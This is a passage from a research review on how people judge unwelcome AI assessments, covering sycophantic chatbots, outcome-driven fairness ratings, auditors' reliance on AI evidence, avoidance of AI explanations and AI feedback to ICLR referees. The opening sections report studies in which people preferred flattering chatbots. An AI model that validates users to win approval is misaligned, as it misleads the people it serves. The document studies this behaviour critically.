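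People preferred the validating chatbots to the challenging ones, and considered the validating ones unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Both kinds had been instructed to take a side, so participants were wrong only about the chatbots that agreed with them. A reviewer with the same habit would check for bias mainly in unwelcome assessments, where they would sometimes find it, and would miss the same bias in welcome ones. Some of this suspicion may be the reasonable discounting of surprising reports described in the previous section, but that does not justify calling a one-sided chatbot unbiased.

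Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, studied a situation closer to an approval decision. They told participants about an AI system that looks for unusual patterns in the decisions of banks and courts. In one story, the AI found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage requests from same-sex couples. In another, it found that a judge ruled unusually often against corporations in pollution cases. Participants said whether the person should be investigated based on the AI's finding, whether they trusted the AI's judgement, and whether the AI was being fair.

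In the first two experiments, with 201 and 301 people, support for an investigation depended partly on whether the finding suited the participant's politics, even after Liu and Moore controlled for general attitudes to AI. The effect was larger among liberals, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, though both samples leaned left. Trust and perceived fairness clearly followed the same pattern only in the second experiment, so some people in the first may have hesitated to act on a finding without thinking much less of the AI that produced it. The stories had no correct answer, because an unusual pattern of decisions does not prove prejudice.

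A reviewer's politics can affect how impartial an AI seems before it has recommended anything. In *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025) found that people accepted AI advisers on public policy more, and thought them more impartial, when the existing policy leaned away from their own politics. This held for both liberals and conservatives. Each side apparently thought AI might upset the current policy, and judged its impartiality by whether they would welcome that. The pattern did not extend to other kinds of policy adviser.

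In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi asked 76 participants at LUISS University in Rome to judge 30 short news items, each known to be either true or false. Participants could earn €5 for each correct answer among three selected at random. For the last ten items, the screen also showed an AI system's estimate of the probability that the item was true, but participants made the final decision on every item.

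The AI's estimates did not improve accuracy, which stayed between 80% and 84%. Participants became more inclined to reject items. They rejected about 18% of the true ones when the AI's estimate was on the screen, up from about 12% in the previous ten items, though that rise was only marginally significant.

They also tended to accept false news that suited their political views and reject true news that did not. Manghi compared people who were neutral on an issue with people whose position strongly favoured the wrong answer. Such a position added about 6 percentage points to the chance of a mistake when no AI was involved, and about 15 when the AI's estimate was on the screen.

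In Manghi's analysis, participants seemed to disregard AI estimates near the middle of the scale, roughly 35–65%, whichever side the news favoured, so the analysis does not support the conclusion that they ignored the AI whenever it contradicted their politics. Disregarding these estimates is reasonable, since an estimate of 50% carries almost no information. Politics appears to have affected how participants read the news itself, and the AI's estimate did not correct their reading. The increase from 6 to 15 points is also less certain than it looks, because everyone went through the stages in the same order with different news items in each, and the last set of items may have divided people more.

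### Disliking an answer and judging it wrong

A reviewer may give a low rating because they think the answer is false, because they think the source is biased, or because they found the conversation unpleasant. Only the first reason is a judgement about the assessment itself, and several of these experiments suggest that perceived bias or an unpleasant conversation can lower approval even when the reviewer doesn't think the answer is false.

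Ibrahim and colleagues asked the 500 participants why they had made their choice. Those who picked the sycophantic version were more likely to say it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging one. They were not significantly more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging version more often said it gave the most objective advice. In an earlier study, 391 participants rated the sycophantic version well above the neutral one for emotional support and recognition, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

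Rathje and colleagues similarly found that validation explained why people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots, while a one-sided choice of facts explained why their opinions became more extreme and more certain. People can also avoid a system for reasons unrelated to its answers. *Artificial (Partisan) Intelligence?* reports that people were less likely to use an AI system when they thought its developers had different politics from their own, and that their beliefs about its accuracy did not explain this.

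People can rate an assessment poorly and still act on it. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated disapproving replies lower than endorsing ones, yet 75% of those who received disapproval apologised or admitted fault in messages to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who received endorsement. The study had no neutral group, so it is unclear how much of that difference came from disapproval making people more contrite and how much from endorsement making them less so.

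In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) recorded decisions instead of ratings. They asked 81 people to choose one of three diagnoses for a described patient, played them a spoken AI recommendation, and let them choose again. Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. A human-like voice with breaths and hesitations made no detectable difference compared with a flat synthetic one. Confidence rose after agreement but barely changed after contradiction, so many people accepted the AI's answer without feeling any surer of it. Participants had no attachment to their diagnosis beyond having just picked it, and nobody scored the answers as right or wrong. The manager has had weeks to become convinced that her project is ready, so she may be harder to persuade.

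However, someone who enjoys an AI's agreement may also come to believe that it is good at its job. Cheng and colleagues' participants also trusted the endorsing AI's ability 6–8% more, and trusting its ability means expecting it to be right. Ibrahim and colleagues had people use one version of an AI for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice than those with the neutral version, but they felt no more certain of their own views.

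The harm done by a reviewer's dislike of an assessment depends on what the reviewer's approval controls. The manager might find the "not ready" verdict disrespectful, give it two out of five and still sign it, because she accepts that the recovery test never happened. Her low score would not be evidence that she had wrongly rejected it. But if her employer uses those scores to decide which AI system to keep, or a developer uses them to train the next one, her dislike could count against an accurate system even though she never thought its verdict was wrong.

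## When the assessment costs the reviewer or the employer

Organisations often collect ratings of an AI system from people whose pay, workload or job application the system has just decided. These people have more at stake than someone discussing a four-day week with a chatbot. In most experiments on the effect of such a stake, participants receive a decision and have no authority to reject it.

### People who receive the decision

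Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. They told the workers that the site was testing an algorithm for awarding its "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read how developers had built the algorithm and saw how often it made mistakes about different groups. Some saw error rates of about 6.4% for every group, while others saw large gaps, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The workers then submitted their ID and learned that they had passed or failed. The result was random, as the researchers explained afterwards.

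Failing lowered a worker's rating of the algorithm's fairness by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while the unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. By those figures, a worker who passed under the biased algorithm would give a fairness rating about 0.6 points higher than a worker who failed under the unbiased one.

Some of this could be reasonable doubt, since 426 of the 579 workers had expected to pass. But the other 153, who had expected to fail, also rated the algorithm as less fair when it failed them than when it passed them. The evidence is weaker in this smaller group (p = 0.02), but it suggests that surprise does not explain the whole effect.

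The workers cared much less about procedure. Some read that staff would consider each of the algorithm's decisions case by case, and some read that the organisation published details of how the algorithm worked. These and the other facts about how developers had built and used the algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in fairness ratings.

*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 929 participants, using four scenarios in which an AI system distributed something people wanted. Whether the result favoured the participant was the strongest single predictor of how fair they thought the system was, how much they trusted it, whether they accepted its decision and whether they would use it. How much participants were told about how the system worked had no overall effect.

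These allocations were imagined, but some of the same researchers have studied real ones. Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, followed 329 students in 39 university courses as they received topics for presentations and projects. The procedure was the same in every course, but some students heard that an AI had allocated the topics and others that the lecturer had. In about half of the courses, students also heard that the process was fair. Neither message affected the students' trust, emotional reactions or sense of fairness, all of which were strongly associated with how much they liked their topic. However, the students themselves rated how favourable the outcome was, so some may have marked down their topic because they disliked the process. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning results at random.

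### Bad news from a machine

People sometimes take bad news better from an AI than from a person. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, report six experiments with 2,794 participants, including business students in Asia and working adults in the United States. Participants imagined a dispute at work, such as a colleague taking credit for their work, and then read that a human manager or an AI system had decided for or against them. They thought a favourable decision was fair whoever had made it, but they thought an unfavourable one was fairer, and were more willing to accept it, when it came from the AI. Choi and Chao attribute this to the belief that AI is unemotional.

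*Thumbs Up or Down*, which covers eleven studies of consumers, reports that people reacted less warmly to good news from an algorithm than to the same news from a human, and that the difference was smaller for bad news. As in the experiments above, reactions to good and bad news were more similar when a machine delivered the news. The two sets of experiments differ mainly in whether the machine made reactions to bad news less negative or reactions to good news less positive.

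If this carries over to approval steps, the manager might resent a "not ready" verdict less from an AI than from a colleague. But participants in these experiments could not overrule the decision, whereas the manager can refuse to sign. Someone with no power to change a bad result may find it easier to accept if she can believe it was impartial.

### Complaints and ratings as oversight

Some organisations rely on complaints, appeals and satisfaction scores to find out when an AI system is going wrong, so the people who complain are reviewers of a sort.

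Suppose 1,000 people apply for a qualification, half of them deserve it, and an AI judges 90% of each half correctly. It rejects 500 people, 450 of them rightly. If everyone it rejects is equally likely to complain, nine complaints in ten will be about accurate decisions. Even if the wrongly rejected are three times as likely to complain, three-quarters of the complaints will still be mistaken. The 50 people who passed but should have failed have no reason to complain, so complaints won't reveal half of the AI's errors.

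Average ratings have a related weakness, because an organisation that tuned its algorithm to please the people it judged could do about as well by lowering the standard as by making the algorithm fairer. If the effects that Wang and colleagues measured did not change with the pass rate, raising it from 50% to 90% would lift the average fairness rating by about 0.41 points, and removing the bias against women and other groups would lift it by 0.40.

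A fall in complaints is not reassuring either. In an article for managers, Chao and Choi (2026) write that people are far less inclined to question or appeal an unfavourable decision if an AI made it. A company that replaced human decision-makers with AI might therefore receive fewer appeals even if the decisions were no better. The difference disappeared when participants read a reminder that AI systems often reproduce human biases, so the number of appeals may also depend on whether AI bias has been in the news. Chao and Choi recommend tracking complaints and appeals alongside regular audits, but their results suggest that the audits should carry more weight.

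None of these studies had a correct answer to check the decision against. They show that a loss lowers people's opinion of an AI system, but they don't measure how often a loss leads someone with authority to reject an accurate assessment.

### Auditors and a client who wants no adjustment

Auditors are closer to the manager's position, because they decide what to do about evidence that somebody would prefer them to ignore. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate and varied whether it came from a human specialist or an AI system at the auditors' own firm. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail.

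The participants were 170 auditors from the four largest accounting firms, averaging about four years' experience. Each played the auditor in charge of checking a bank's allowance for loan losses, the money it sets aside for loans it does not expect to recover. A bank that sets aside too little reports higher earnings than it should. The audit firm's evidence implied that this bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million, mostly because it had assumed high values for the property securing its loans. The bank's management was confident in its method and preferred to make no adjustment.

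Commerford and colleagues also varied the bank's method. In the more structured version, the bank updated property values by uniformly applying market data it had selected itself. In the less structured version, it relied on the judgement of its loan officers and credit analysts. The table shows the average adjustment auditors proposed.

| Bank's method | Evidence from a human specialist | Evidence from the AI |
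|---|---|---|
| More structured | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Less structured | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

With the more structured method, auditors moved about 71% of the way from the bank's figure to their firm's when a human specialist supplied the evidence, and 40% of the way when the AI did. The evidence was identical, and both groups had read that their firm approved of its source. With the less structured method, the difference between human and AI evidence was small and not statistically significant.

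Auditors thought more highly of the bank's evidence when its method was structured, whether the AI or another source had contradicted it. But this led to significantly smaller adjustments only when the contradiction came from the AI. Auditors seem to have found the AI's evidence easier to set aside once the bank gave them a respectable reason. That reason was weaker than it looked, because a bank that chooses its own price index can shift the value of every loan at once.

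A smaller adjustment suits the client because it leaves reported earnings higher. It can also suit the auditor, because the client pays the auditor's firm and the auditor would have to argue with the client's managers over a larger adjustment. In real audits, the prospect of regulatory scrutiny and lawsuits gives the auditor a reason to favor the larger one.

The experiment does not isolate the motive to please the client. In all four conditions, management wanted no adjustment, so a wish to please it cannot by itself explain why participants gave the AI's evidence less weight. The client was also fictional, and participants lost nothing by opposing it. The result is therefore evidence of algorithm aversion in a setting where it happens to help the client. Testing whether the client's wishes made the aversion worse would require varying those wishes, for example by including a bank that did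 not mind an adjustment. The case also had no certain correct answer, because experts can disagree about such an allowance. However, the case materials included a hint that the bank was wrong: it had consulted only the two most aggressive of three property price indices.

The finding that the AI's disadvantage depended on the bank's method was statistically significant among the 170 participants analyzed. That group excluded 29 people who gave wrong answers when asked about the source of the evidence or the bank's method. With them included, the finding was no longer significant (p = 0.16). Only 4% of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, and auditors who use such systems every day may respond differently.

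Later studies have mostly changed the circumstances instead of repeating the experiment. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) predict that auditors will favour human evidence over AI evidence mainly when specialists explain their conclusions in less detail. Gies College of Business (2025) reports on a study by Commerford and Ulla in which auditors' reliance on an AI system depended on how their firm described the system's ability to adapt. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla conclude from earlier research that professionals' reluctance to rely on algorithms varies greatly with the context. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) argue in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* that experienced auditors object less to the technology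 than to how it makes them feel.

### The client's side of the table

The client's own managers have a more obvious interest in the result. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Audit Evidence on Auditor-Client Negotiations*, Godewatta, Phang and colleagues (2025) asked financial executives to play managers whose auditor had proposed adjusting the value of a patent. The evidence came from either an AI system or human specialists, and the adjustment was either within or above the range the manager had expected. The executives then set out their negotiating position, including their counter-offer and the most they would concede.

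When the adjustment was within the expected range, the executives conceded more to the AI's evidence than to the human specialists'. When it was larger than expected, and so would cost more, they conceded less to the AI's evidence and found the AI less credible.

This resembles what Thaler found with political messages, where people's preferences acted mainly through their trust in the source. But an unexpectedly large adjustment is surprising as well as expensive, so the executives may have had an honest reason to doubt its source, especially if they were less sure about the audit firm's AI than about its human specialists. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would also need to include surprisingly small adjustments. If those damaged the AI's credibility just as much, surprise would be the more likely cause.

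The executives in Godewatta and colleagues' study could resist the adjustment, but they were playing a role and lost no money of their own. The correct value was also uncertain, as in the auditors' experiment.

### When following the AI would have paid

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which participants' choices affected their pay. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The human resources professionals chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of applicants, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

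The applicants were real people who had already done a task. The job applicants had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The loan applicants had received money to invest and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI help. The rest saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality in its predictions and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI used neither. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

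Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. But even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. As a result, participants who had an AI earned no more than those who did not. They were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

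Before choosing, participants had described the kind of applicant they preferred. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These preferences affected their choices about as strongly with either AI as with none. The AI did affect gender bias. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women over men. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI.

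Of the studies discussed so far, this one comes closest to having all three elements of a decisive study. Participants had real authority over the outcome, the applicants' performance was known, and money was at stake. But participants would have earned money by following the AI's advice, so the experiment cannot show how often people reject good advice to avoid a loss. It does show that people will reject advice that would earn them money, partly in favour of their own preferences. Some may have mistakenly believed that the applicants they preferred would also perform better, and they received no feedback that could have corrected them. In that case, they did not knowingly give up money.

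The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of what was fair, these professionals put the company first. They saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that staff need clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

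Thirteen volunteers are a small sample, and what they told an interviewer may differ from what they do at work. But their answers suggest that removing a reviewer's personal stake, one of the remedies discussed later, would not be enough. If the manager's employer abolished her bonus, she might still refuse to sign a correct "not ready" verdict because she thought the company wanted the launch. She could be wrong about that, since a company that loses its customers' records may regret launching on time. A reviewer who puts the company first is acting on her own idea of what it wants, and a launch date is usually easier to see than the damage from a failure that may never happen.

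### Choosing not to look

In the studies so far, everyone had seen the unwelcome assessment before responding to it, but a reviewer can also avoid seeing it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. Participants acted as loan officers for two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI's recommendation or override it and treat the two equally.

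In the preregistration *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), Chan planned for 2,500 participants in one part of the study. Half received a fixed bonus of $0.50. The others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid, which aligned their interests with the lender's. Many participants could choose whether to see the AI's predictions and whether to see an explanation of them. The explanation might reveal that the AI had counted a borrower's race or gender against them.

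According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the predictions and less likely to look at the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary, reports that they avoided the explanation more often by 8.8 percentage points.

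In another version, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. The difference between the two groups almost vanished, so these participants were not simply avoiding extra reading. The difference also shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial.

The participants had some reason to expect that the explanation would cost them money. When it showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's predicted risk, people were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally. Altiorem calls this a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18 to 26%. Most people therefore still followed the AI after learning that it discriminated, but some gave up a better chance of the bonus.

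Chan's results fit older research on deliberate ignorance. In a 2007 experiment, Dana, Weber and Kuang asked people to choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each of them. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, the researchers hid the stranger's payments, and there was an even chance that the $6 option was also better for the stranger. Participants could click a button to see the payments for free. Nearly half did not click, and when the payments were the same as in the first version, well under half of participants chose the equal split. The researchers called the freedom that ignorance gave people "moral wiggle room".

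Refusing to read the explanation is puzzling if people care only about results, because free information can't hurt someone who can ignore it. A loan officer who cared only about her bonus could read the explanation and follow the AI anyway, and one who cared only about fairness would want to read it. Refusing makes most sense for someone who wants the bonus but would feel obliged to risk it if she knew the AI had discriminated.

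Other people do not necessarily accept ignorance as an excuse. Chan let participants reduce the bonuses of others who had made a selfish decision, at a small cost to themselves. These participants took away 13.3% of the earnings of people whose pay depended on repayment and who had accepted a biased recommendation. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

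Not looking at a finding leaves a different record from rejecting it. If the manager reads that nobody has tested recovery from a server failure and refuses to sign, the file shows what she knew and what she decided. If the AI instead gives a verdict of "ready" with a link to a list of untested features, and she signs without opening the link, the file shows an acceptance. An employer that counted overrides to find self-interested reviewers would miss her, and might even conclude from her high acceptance rate that she trusts the AI too much.

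The two also affect the reviewer's beliefs differently. A reviewer who reads an unwelcome finding may be persuaded by it, even if she begins by looking for a flaw. If she never reads it, her opinion doesn't change, and she can truthfully say that she knew of no problem. Similarly, Eil and Rao's participants became reluctant to learn more about themselves after bad news.

However, leaving an explanation unopened does not prove a motive. In a second experiment with no conflict between profit and fairness, Chan asked participants to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The AI had labelled the loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had spent two years out of work. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

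This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the AI had marked the borrower down for the gap, participants would now know that its label was probably too harsh. But the amount they were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% when Chan walked them through the reasoning. Reviewers may therefore leave an explanation unread because they do not realise how useful it would be alongside what they already know. The comparison between pay conditions is better evidence of a motive, because there is no obvious reason why a bonus for repayment would make people worse at judging an explanation's value only when it might mention race or gender.

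## When the assessment criticises the reviewer's own work or skill

The manager was responsible for testing recovery from a server failure, so the "not ready" verdict reflects on her as well as on the project. She may refuse to sign because accepting the verdict would make her think less of herself, or because her boss would take her signature as an admission of fault. Only the second motive depends on who else reads the file.

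Psychologists have long observed such defensiveness in people whose work others criticise. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites research finding that negative feedback at work provoked denial and that employees protected themselves from it mainly by rejecting it. Some of the experiments described earlier also found that people gave less weight to bad news about their own intelligence than to good news.

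However, a reviewer who rejects an AI's criticism may just distrust machines rather than be protecting herself. Distrust of machines would lead her to discount an AI's criticism of anybody's work, while self-protection would lead her to resist criticism of her own work in particular, even from a human. An experiment could separate the two by asking pairs of people to judge the same correct criticisms of a piece of work that only one of them had written, with half of the criticisms attributed to an AI and half to a human expert.

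Nobody seems to have run exactly that experiment. Another approach is to keep the AI the same and change how reviewers feel about themselves by having them write about their own careers. If their distrust is only about the machine, the writing shouldn't affect it. A team of accounting researchers has tried this with auditors.

### Auditors reminded of their weakest skills

Auditors in Commerford and colleagues' study gave less weight to evidence from an AI than from a human specialist, and they could have been distrustful or defensive. In *Coping with changing skill requirements*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2025) predicted defensiveness. Audit firms have been telling their staff how much data analytics and AI matter, and many experienced auditors regard these as their weaker areas. Advice that relies heavily on AI may remind them that their own expertise is losing value.

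The researchers ran two experiments with highly experienced auditors from several major firms in the Netherlands, and later published them in *Contemporary Accounting Research*. Participants answered on paper and in person to minimise distractions, according to *Study* (Moone, 2026), an article from the business school where three of the four researchers work.

The auditors began by ranking their professional skills. They mostly put analytical thinking and problem solving near the top, and advanced data analytics and IT near the bottom. Some then wrote about their strongest skills and others about their weakest. As far as they knew, this was unrelated to the audit case that followed.

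In the case, a client's managers had proposed a discount rate, the figure that converts future income into a value today. A valuation specialist correctly advised the auditor that the rate was aggressive. The researchers changed only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI, keeping the specialist's qualifications and conclusion the same.

Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the advice less weight when it relied heavily on AI. They also thought the specialist was less competent and the advice was worse. Those who had written about their strengths did not discount the advice in this way. The second experiment added a neutral group, who wrote about what they had seen on their way to work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave AI-reliant advice more weight than this group did. Moone quotes one of the researchers, Sebastian Stirnkorb, describing the effects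 as strong and consistent, but gives no figures.

Writing about one's own skills for a few minutes provides no information about a specialist's advice. If it changes how much weight auditors give that advice, at least one group must be weighing it wrongly. Here the advice was sound, so the auditors who discounted it were wrong. Peecher and colleagues point out that these auditors became more willing to accept the managers' aggressive figure. They may have felt they were being properly sceptical of AI while becoming less sceptical of the client.

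A more innocent explanation is that an auditor who has just written about her poor grasp of data analytics may hesitate to rely on AI-based work because she concludes that she can't check it. That would be a respectable reason for caution in a profession that has to justify its conclusions, but it would not explain why these auditors thought less of the specialist, whose competence had nothing to do with their own. General self-confidence doesn't explain the results well either, because people who feel more confident in their own judgement would normally be expected to take less advice, and these auditors took more.

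The experiments do not show whether reflecting on one's strengths improves judgement or only makes people more willing to accept advice. All the advice was good, so an auditor who accepted more of it was bound to do better. If some of the AI-reliant advice had been wrong, the exercise might have led auditors to accept that too.

The advice was also easier for the auditors to accept than the assessment is for the manager. It came from a human specialist who used AI, and it contradicted the client rather than the auditors, so they could follow it without admitting a mistake. Strikingly, they became defensive anyway, but how strongly reviewers would react to direct criticism is still a guess.

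### Being seen to follow an AI

The auditors' writing exercise affected how they saw themselves. Almog (2025) tested the other motive, concern about how someone else sees you, in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*. The concern was "non-instrumental" because the other person's opinion could not affect participants' pay or prospects.

Almog recruited 220 people in the United States to identify 50 blurred images, choosing each time from 16 categories such as "bear", "clock" and "truck". After each choice, participants saw an AI's answer and could switch to it if it differed from their own. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. Almog had also warned them that it sometimes missed images that look easy to people, so that they would not lose trust in it after one silly mistake. Everyone received $7, plus $5 if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct.

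All participants had to join a one- to two-minute video call at the end to find out whether they had won the bonus. Almog told half of them that the researcher on the call would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. They would not have to explain themselves, and they had no reason to expect to meet the researcher again.

| | Call about the bonus only | Call also reviewing AI use |
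|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| First answer correct | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |

When people expected a review, they followed the AI less often, by 4.5 percentage points, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points, even though they were paid only for accuracy. The prospect of a review made them keep more of their own wrong answers. It does not seem to have made them try harder or see better, since neither their first answers nor the time they took showed a statistically significant difference.

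When the review led participants to turn down an AI answer, their chance of being right fell by about 60 percentage points on average (2.7 divided by 4.5). Almog calculates that they gave up answers that were 85% likely to be right for answers that were about 25% likely to be right. Both percentages are probably a little high, because the 85% covers all the images, including those where the AI and the participant agreed, and the AI must have been right less often when they disagreed. The 60-point gap does not depend on this.

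The table also shows how often participants rejected the AI's answer without any review. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in the first group kept their own answer about 21% of the time, compared with 28% in the second. Three-quarters of the second group's rejections would therefore have happened anyway. Accepting every AI answer would have given both groups about 85%.

Participants' reports fit Almog's explanation. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people whose AI use was under review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of the 110 others. Only 38 strongly agreed that they had made good use of the AI's recommendations, compared with 55 in the other group, so some of them seem to have known that they were underusing them.

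In an exploratory analysis, the effect came almost entirely from participants who were not white. The review reduced their use of the AI by 9.6 points more than it reduced white participants' use, which hardly changed. Almog treats this finding as suggestive, and it is based on smaller groups than the main result. If it holds elsewhere, workplace monitoring of AI use could disadvantage some employees for reasons unrelated to their ability.

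This experiment is one of the few that combine known correct answers, real authority to reject the AI's advice and a personal downside to accepting it. But the downside was being seen to rely on an AI, and the AI did not criticise anyone. Reliance and criticism are hard to separate completely here, because Almog defined AI use as the share of rounds in which a participant abandoned a first answer. A high score would have shown the researcher both how much a participant relied on the AI and how often they thought their own first answer was wrong. Participants may have minded revealing either. It is also unclear whether they would have been equally reluctant to be seen relying on a human adviser.

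Research on auditors suggests that being seen to take human help can put a person at a disadvantage. Poole Thought Leadership (2026), a publication of North Carolina State University, describes a paper by Joe Brazel and co-authors on senior auditors who had worked with specialists in data analytics. Their managers considered them more competent for it, but relied less on the analytics work that these auditors later produced on their own. Brazel and his co-authors worry that this will discourage the auditors who most need help from asking for it. If so, embarrassment about taking advice is partly a sensible response to how colleagues react, and telling people to get over it would not change those reactions.

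An approval step makes this kind of embarrassment more likely because it leaves a record. As Almog notes, advice from a colleague in a meeting is harder to attribute and confirm afterwards than an AI's recommendation, which leaves a lasting record that is easy to audit. The manager's signature would show that she had called her project ready before the AI found that it wasn't. But the record could also encourage her to sign, because refusing a correct verdict might look worse than signing it if her employer regularly checked refusals against what happened after launch.

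### Referees whose reviews an AI criticised

The closest thing to a large test of how reviewers respond to AI criticism of their own work took place at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. Authors there often complain that referees' reports on their papers are vague, mistaken or rude. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system built to point out these problems to referees politely.

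The system looked for comments that were too vague to act on, questions the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a referee submitted a report, the system posted suggestions that only the referee and the conference's organisers could see. Referees knew that an AI had written the suggestions and could ignore them. Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reports for the system to check, and 18,946 of those received feedback. Most of the other selected reports were good enough not to need it.

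Referees revised 26.6% of the reports that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so the feedback led to a revision in roughly one case in six. Referees adopted 17.7% of all the suggestions, according to an estimate by Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model that the feedback system also used. Those who revised their reports adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they received, so referees differed mainly in whether they used the feedback at all.

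The suggestions seem to have been useful. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reports with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reports whose referees had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the suggestions that referees ignored, which may have been worse.

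The other 82% were not necessarily mistaken rejections. Nobody checked whether each suggestion was right, and even a reasonable request for more detail may not be worth a volunteer's time. Referees who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to revise, possibly because they had more time or were more conscientious, and neither explanation has much to do with pride.

The criticism was also mild. One model in the system deleted any feedback that seemed superficial or nitpicking, to avoid annoying referees. The system rarely claimed that a referee had misunderstood a paper, because it had to be certain of the error and quote the passage that proved it. Most of its feedback asked referees to be more specific. Thakkar and colleagues found no significant difference in how often referees took up different kinds of suggestion, but almost none of the kinds they compared involved telling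 referees they were wrong.

In one example from Thakkar and colleagues, a referee had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper appeared to give results for Llama 2 and asked whether this answered the question. The referee changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Thakkar and colleagues count this as feedback that the referee incorporated, and perhaps the referee had wanted to know about Llama 3 from the start. But the referee could also have been accepting the correction without conceding anything. A record of whether people changed their work isn't enough to tell which happened.

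In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 referees and interviewed nine to learn why they reacted as they did. Of the 51, 78% had considered revising their report and 57% had done so. The 57% is about twice the revision rate in the trial, so the survey probably attracted unusually engaged referees.

Some interviews suggest wounded pride. One PhD student disliked the tool because it was "like a critic" that found fault with a finished draft. He guessed that senior referees would ask why an expert needed to hear this from an AI. Another referee was more confident in his own review than in the AI's requests for further explanation.

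In the survey, referees with more experience were less likely to revise, which offers some support for the student's guess. The correlation was modest (−0.30) and the only significant one of several that Chen and colleagues tested, so it may be a coincidence. Experienced referees may also revise less because their first reports are better or because they have less time to return to them.

A more common complaint was that the feedback was generic. Several interviewees compared it to a checklist or said it showed no understanding of the paper. The complaint may well have been fair, since the system ran on a model from June 2024, far weaker than today's. But a defensive referee would say the same thing, just as the auditors who had dwelt on their weakest skills thought the specialist less competent. A referee's complaint that the feedback was useless is therefore weak evidence about the feedback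 unless someone without a stake has also judged it.

Reviewers may also reject an assessment because acting on it takes effort. Some ICLR referees considered a revision but didn't make it, even when they agreed with the suggestion, and one of them attributed this to laziness. There, as at an approval step, the assessment had no effect unless somebody acted on it. The manager could likewise agree with the whole "not ready" review and leave it unsigned because signing would start a month of work.

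### Being told that others disagree

Criticism does not always provoke resistance. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues thought it might when they asked 643 people to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then revisit their estimates. Most people underestimate how much human judgements vary, so learning that their own were inconsistent with other people's could be surprising and unflattering.

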